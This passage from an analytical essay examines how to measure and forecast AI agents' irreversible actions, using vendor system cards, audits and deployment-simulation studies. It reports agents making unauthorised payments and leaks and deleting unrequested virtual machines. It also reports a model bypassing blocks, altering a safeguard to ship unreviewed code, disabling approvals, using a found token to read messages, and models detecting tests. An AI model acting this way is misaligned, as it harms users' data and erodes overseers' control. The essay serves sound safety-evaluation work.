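| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The scores have hardly changed. For payments and important messages they were almost perfect from the start, so the test can measure little improvement, and differences of one or two hundredths may be noise.

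Of OpenAI's tests, this one is the most relevant to irreversible actions, because payments and messages are among the hardest actions to reverse. But it measures only whether the model requests approval, and approval doesn't make a payment any easier to reverse.

### Unauthorised actions in a simulated workplace

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The safety and alignment chapters of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report a broader test in place of the overwriting test. In it, models work with realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The testers deliberately made the tasks risky, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely.

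OpenAI ran the test with and without the confirmation policy, which users get by default. The table shows how often each kind of bad outcome occurred.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
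| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Adding the policy to Sol cut unauthorised transactions almost as much as replacing Sol with Astra did. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, so a company that writes its own confirmation policy can't assume OpenAI's figures hold for its agent.

The policy also changes how much progress the test shows on destructive actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, and includes data loss among its examples. Without the policy, the rate fell from 2.9% for Sol to zero for Astra. With the policy, which is how most people use the models, Sol, Astra, Terra and Luna all scored 0.0%.

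The difference in setting helps explain why Sol scored 0.0% even though its users reported deletions in July. The test uses office applications, while Shumer and Bruno Lemos lost their data to commands that ran on a computer without a sandbox. OpenAI had also trained the GPT-5.6 models further against destructive behaviour after the July reports. It notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of older models.

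Another new test resembles the start of the PocketOS incident, when an agent hit a login problem and used a token it had found elsewhere. The model meets a barrier during a task, such as an "access denied" message, and the testers record whether it looks for a way around it. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol did so in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. OpenAI describes most of these situations as low-stakes and ran the test without its other safeguards. Going around a barrier is not itself irreversible, but it can let an agent do something that is.

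OpenAI later adapted the workplace test for dots, its always-on agents, which Astra powers. It kept only the cases most likely to go wrong. The overall rate was 0.84%, lower than Astra's 3.0% on the easier version, probably mainly because it covers only severe misbehaviour.

Dots work through many tasks in a row, so OpenAI also tested whether they confuse the permissions for one task with those for another. When it raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate violation, such as an unrequested edit to a shared document, rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. Testing tasks one at a time would miss many of these mistakes.

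### Claude and hard-to-reverse actions

Anthropic comes closer to testing explicitly for irreversibility with its automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude models through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that the new model is much less likely than other recent models to take "hard-to-reverse actions" or to exceed the limits people set for it.

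Such comparisons help in choosing between models. If one model takes hard-to-reverse actions half as often as another in the same scenarios, it may well be safer elsewhere too. But a company planning a deployment would also want to know the actual rates, because "much less likely" could describe a fall from 20% to 5% or from 0.2% to 0.05%.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The model's internal activity during these actions showed signs that it recognised them as transgressions. Better knowledge of the rules might therefore not be enough to prevent such actions, which is a reason to test what a model does as well as what it can explain.

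According to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested the model as an agent in Claude Code and in computer use without the additional protections it applies in production. Many of OpenAI's tests were also run with the safeguards partly off. This is a sensible way to study the model itself, since the protections would hide some of its mistakes. But customers use the model with the protections on, and may add a sandbox or an approval step.

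### Why a failure rate on hard cases is not a frequency

Suppose a company reads that Sol overwrote a user's work in 17% of OpenAI's test attempts, and wants to know how often this will happen in its own office. The test planted a conflict in every task. The rate in the office depends on how often conflicts arise there:

$$\text{rate in use} = \text{share of tasks with a conflict} \times \text{failure rate when there is one}$$

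If one task in 1,000 involves a conflict, Sol would overwrite someone's work in 0.017% of tasks. If several people edit the same files all day and one task in 20 involves a conflict, the rate would be 0.85%, 50 times as high, even though Sol's test score is the same. Both estimates may be too high, because ordinary conflicts are probably easier to notice than those testers design to make a model fail.

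The payment results show how much the difficulty of the cases matters. Sol scored 0.98 on the confirmation test, which suggests that it failed to ask about 2% of the time. In the simulated workplace, its rate of unauthorised transactions was 7.4% with a confirmation policy and 38.0% without one. These tests don't measure exactly the same thing, but someone could cite any of the three figures as Sol's rate of unapproved payments.

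Small changes to a test's instructions can have large effects on its results. OpenAI's card includes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 attempts (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was out of bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Real users' instructions vary far more than these two versions did.

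Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that checks models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that a low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Zeros need care as well. In one of OpenAI's tests, dots received misleading notifications that encouraged inappropriate actions, and misbehaved in none of 151 tasks. If an agent fails in a share $p$ of tasks, independently each time, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ tasks is $(1-p)^N$. This chance drops below 5% only when $p$ is larger than roughly $3/N$:

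$$\frac{3}{151} \approx 2\%$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%, even for tasks exactly like those in the test. Testers would need about 375 tasks without a failure to rule out a rate above 0.8% with the same confidence, and about 300,000 to rule out a rate above one in 100,000.

Even with enough tasks of the right kind, these tests would not measure the irreversible share, because most of them count only unauthorised actions. The mailing agent that sends a newsletter to 10,000 customers as instructed would pass all of OpenAI's tests.

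## Could a trial before release forecast the irreversible share?

A trial has to start from ordinary tasks, instead of deliberately hard ones, to forecast what an agent will do in ordinary use. OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation, in which its staff replay past real conversations or tasks with an unreleased model. They have used it to forecast misbehaviour. Nobody appears to have used it to forecast irreversible actions, but most of the method would also work for that.

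### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described five steps.

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply, using software that resembles the real product.
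3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. An AI model labels each reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same labels to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded business accounts and Codex, so this part of the evidence covers chat and not agents at work.

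The table shows the rates per 100,000 replies for four of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked for GPT-5.4. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
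| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for tool results predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low and predicted a fall when the rate rose.

Most errors in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were much smaller. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. If forecasts of the irreversible share were equally accurate, the forecast for a real share of 0.8% would typically be 0.5% or 1.2%. If the forecast were off by a factor of 21, in the same direction as the one for calculator hacking, it would be 0.04%.

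Deployment simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The gap narrowed when Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, with deployment simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

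Deployment simulation was no better overall for GPT-5.4 than a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only three of the nine whose rates changed less. A company could likewise forecast its irreversible share by assuming that the old model's share will continue. A trial is worth the effort mainly when the new model acts differently, which the company can't know beforehand.

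The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates. They did so after the model's release because they had improved the software in the meantime. To find the source of the errors, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

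### Simulating an agent's tools

Regenerating a chat reply affects nobody, but an unreleased agent that repeated a past task with live tools could delete a customer's database table or resend an email. To prevent this, a second AI model, called a tool simulator, supplies plausible tool responses so that the agent never acts on real systems.

Williams and colleagues tested a simulator on roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. They gave it the record of the original run and a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and it could actually run commands on that copy if they needed no network. It could also look up past tool calls and their responses, and read from network services without changing them. The original record helps the simulator reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected failures often lead agents to misbehave.

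Another model judged how realistic the simulations were by trying to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra context and 49.5% of the time with all of it. Guessing would give 50%.

A simulated run can look realistic but get a detail wrong that changes the count. Suppose the agent tries to delete a table and the simulator reports success, but the real database would have rejected the command because the agent's login lacked permission. The forecast would then include an irreversible action that could not have happened.

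The read-only connections also need care, since even a web request can leak data. Isolation can also fail altogether. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

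### Forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with both Sol and GPT-5.5. An AI monitor rated the last turn of each task from 0 to 4 for severity. Severity 3 means behaviour a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

The replays predicted that Sol would reach severity 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol, although it describes the absolute rates as low. The match is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol, so the forecast was partly based on the deployment it was forecasting. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5's chats because it had changed the simulation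 software too much since making them.

Monitoring of real use also found a destructive mistake. A user had authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost. The monitor could classify this as severe straight away, but someone counting irreversible actions would first have to find out whether that work existed and whether anyone had another copy.

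For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with Astra and Sol.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with a flag at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |

Astra had 53% fewer severe flags, but the counts are small. If the flags were independent, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. In the realism check, the judging model mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI warns that these results are a better guide to risk inside the company than to behaviour among customers.

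### Irreversible actions can be correct

Like most of OpenAI's other tests, these forecasts cover misbehaviour, not the irreversible share. An agent that pays 200 correct invoices by instant transfer takes 200 irreversible actions but should receive no flags for misbehaviour.

Severe misbehaviour can also be easy to reverse. OpenAI describes four of the severity-3 cases from Astra's replays. In one, Astra added fake users to a test workspace by writing directly to the database after it was blocked from adding them the normal way. In another, it changed a safeguard to try to put unreviewed code into production. It also gave an automated helper more permissions than the job needed and turned off approval for each action. Staff could delete the fake users, restore the safeguard and withdraw the permissions, although the effects of anything the new code or the helper had already done might last.

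In the fourth case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Nobody can undo that access, but whether it does lasting harm depends on where the messages' contents go next.

Astra's 0.063% therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.8%, which is a share of tool calls, not tasks, and includes actions that people wanted.

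### A trial that would measure the share

A trial to forecast the irreversible share could keep the replays and the tool simulator but use different labels. The company running it would randomly sample recent tasks from each kind of deployment, such as coding, sales and customer service. The new model would continue each task with simulated tools, and software would record every tool call and its arguments.

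The labels would depend on facts that are rarely in the conversation, so the company would need to save them along with each task.

| Fact to save | Where to find it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Which backups existed and when they expire | The backup system | Counting a table as lost although a copy existed |
| What the agent's login could change | Permission settings | Counting a deletion that the database would have refused |
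| Whether that login could delete the backups | Permission settings | Relying on a backup that the same command would destroy |
| How long a message or payment can be cancelled | Mail and payment settings | Counting a held email as sent |
| Who would receive a message | The address and the staff directory | Treating a customer like a colleague |

Ordinary software could apply most of the rules, but an AI model would still have to judge content, for example whether a correction would make up for a mistaken email. People should check a sample of the labels, because when so few calls are irreversible, false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Some calls would remain unclear, so the company should report the share as a range. If 80 of 10,000 calls were irreversible and another 40 could not be classified, the range would be 0.8% to 1.2%.

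The company should also replay the same tasks with the old model, whose real share it can measure from its logs. The two replays and the real share together give a corrected forecast:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{old model's real share} \times \frac{\text{new model's share in replay}}{\text{old model's share in replay}}$$

Suppose the old model's share is 0.8% in real use but 1.0% in replay, so the simulation overstates it. If the new model's share in replay is 1.5%, which is 1.5 times the old model's, the forecast for real use is $0.8\% \times 1.5 = 1.2\%$. This correction works only if the simulation overstates the share by the same factor for both models. OpenAI compares replays with replays for a similar reason. When it replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own chats, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour.

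Before release, the company would write down its forecast, including the number of irreversible actions per task, which, unlike the share, doesn't fall when the agent reads more. After release, it would classify real calls by the same rules, then do so again 30 days later, when staff know what they managed to restore. It should also check whether the trial's forecast was more accurate than assuming nothing would change.

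Outside researchers could run a weaker version. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from the public collection WildChat instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. They had no comparable test for agents, but public records of agents' work exist. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some of them from the public dataset SWE-chat. Around 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring, and around 2% contained severe exaggerations of success. An outside group could replay the public sessions with a new model, but it probably wouldn't know what backups each programmer had.

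### How many calls a trial needs

If the true share is 0.8%, a trial of 10,000 calls should find about 80 irreversible ones, give or take some luck. If the calls are independent, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.008 \times 0.992}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0017,$$

or 0.17 percentage points either way. The trial would typically give a result between 0.63% and 0.97%.

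But irreversible calls tend to cluster in the same sessions. Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if calls in a session are no more alike than calls from different sessions and 1 if they are all the same. With $m$ calls per session, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

For sessions of 50 calls and a correlation of 0.1, this is $1 + 49 \times 0.1 = 5.9$. The margin is multiplied by the square root of 5.9, or about 2.4, and grows to 0.42 points. The range becomes 0.38% to 1.22%, and the 10,000 calls give about as much precision as 1,700 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be 0.88 points, which is more than the share itself. The true correlation is unknown, but a company could estimate it from its own logs.

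Comparing two models takes many more calls. Suppose the old model's share is 0.8% and the new model's is 1.0%. A trial would need about 35,000 independent calls from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. With sessions of about 50 calls and a correlation of 0.1 between calls in the same session, it would need about 206,000 calls, or 4,100 sessions, from each. Replaying the same tasks with both models should reduce these numbers somewhat. OpenAI's trial of 54,218 tasks was large enough for such a comparison, but a small company with one agent may not have that many past tasks to replay.

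Rare events are harder still. Severity 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan, never occurred in Astra's 54,218 replays. If the tasks were independent, the rule that divides three by the number of trials gives

$$\frac{3}{54{,}218} \approx \frac{1}{18{,}000}.$$

A true rate of 1 in 18,000, or about 55 events in a million tasks, is therefore still possible. Tasks from the same employee or project are probably not independent. If the trial's tasks carried only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, the limit would rise to about 1 in 3,300. It would rise further if the monitor failed to recognise such behaviour.

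The overall irreversible share is easier to estimate than the rate of most misbehaviour because it is larger. It is 0.8%, or 800 in 100,000, while the most common misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's chats occurred in 322 of every 100,000 replies. The worst irreversible actions, such as wiping a company's only database, are presumably far rarer. OpenAI says its chat experiments can't be expected to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

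Williams and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, replaying more of the risky tasks and then correcting for their larger share of the sample. Suppose 1% of a company's tasks give the agent access to a production database. The trial could draw half its tasks from this group. If agents caused a permanent loss in 0.5% of those tasks and in none of the others, the company would multiply 0.5% by the group's real share of tasks, 1%, and forecast a loss in 0.005% of all tasks, or 1 in 20,000. This helps only if the company knows which tasks are risky.

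### What changes after release

Replayed tasks come from past customers with past tools, so a forecast based on them can miss a change in who uses the model. For example, a provider's calls might come from sales agents, with an irreversible share of 20%, and coding agents, with a share of 0.1%. If a new model attracts more sales teams and sales agents go from making 1% of the calls to 3%, the overall irreversible share rises from 0.3% to 0.7%, although neither kind of agent has changed. Publishing a separate forecast for each kind of deployment would avoid this problem, because customers could look up the one that resembles their own.

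Reweighting can't account for a tool that didn't exist when the old tasks were recorded. For example, an agent that gains a payment tool at launch will make no payments in the replays.

In OpenAI's chat forecasts, flaws in the simulation caused more error than changes in what users asked for. But Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. They suggest replaying only the most recent traffic.

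Users also change how much freedom they give an agent. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users are about twice as likely as new ones to let the agent run without manual approval. A replay reuses the user's old messages, so it can't show how much freedom the same person will allow six months later. Suppose an agent proposes 20 emails a week and a new user approves 10. If the user later approves all of them automatically, the number of irreversible actions doubles even though the model and its proposals are the same.

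Simulating several turns would require inventing the user's future behaviour, and in Williams and colleagues' early experiments with chat it did not noticeably improve the forecasts. It could matter more for agents, because replaying a single turn would miss a loss that takes several, such as when data is deleted after an earlier change shortened how long backups are kept.

### Models that recognise a trial

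Models may behave differently when they detect a test, but replays of real chats are hard to distinguish from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. In every group of conventional tests, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the conversations, often by obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

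Simulated tools give agents more signs that they are being tested. In the trial of 54,218 tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. OpenAI repeated its comparison using only tasks in which neither model had voiced such a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This suggests that the suspicions the models wrote down don't explain the difference, but a model could suspect a test without writing it down. The problem may also be growing, since Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra.

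A model's awareness of being tested could bias a forecast in either direction. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested. That would make a trial's forecast too optimistic. But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

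Agents' performance seemed to depend more on what they believed the test was for than on knowing that it was a test. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were being evaluated, performance did not change significantly. Telling them the right purpose or a wrong one changed performance substantially, in opposite directions. An agent that believes a trial measures how much work it finishes might send every email it drafts, while one that believes the trial measures caution might ask before sending each one.

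The correction based on the old model would remove this bias only if both models recognised the simulation equally often and reacted in the same way. Astra and Sol differed by a factor of more than three in how often they voiced a suspicion. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues more generally that researchers can't check whether a measure of test awareness works without data on how the model behaves in real deployment, which they don't have before release.

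### Learning from a staged release

Anthropic concluded from its study of agent autonomy that effective oversight will need new ways of monitoring agents after release. In that study, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it didn't come only from better models. A trial of any one model before release would not have predicted it.

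A developer can reply that a model can be released in stages. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's use as a coding agent even among its own staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company then gave the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The first organisations have real customers, backups and payment systems, so their logs could supply facts that no simulation contains. The developer could also decide in advance what would stop the rollout. If the trial forecast an irreversible share of 0.8% with a margin of 0.42 percentage points, a share of 2% in the first stage would be a good reason to pause and investigate.

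The irreversible actions in the first stage of a release are real, however, and the first customers may be unusual. If they are large companies with good backups and careful supervision, their irreversible share could be well below that of the small businesses that join later. Calls from one organisation also tend to resemble each other, so we may learn less from a million calls from ten companies than from 100,000 calls from a thousand companies.

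A trial of a few days is also too short. Staff may need weeks to discover a mistake and find out whether they can restore the data, and users need months to become confident enough to stop approving each action. A first stage of 30 days would let the developer determine whether most deletions can be reversed, but many card payments would still be open to a chargeback, and users would still be fairly new to the agent.
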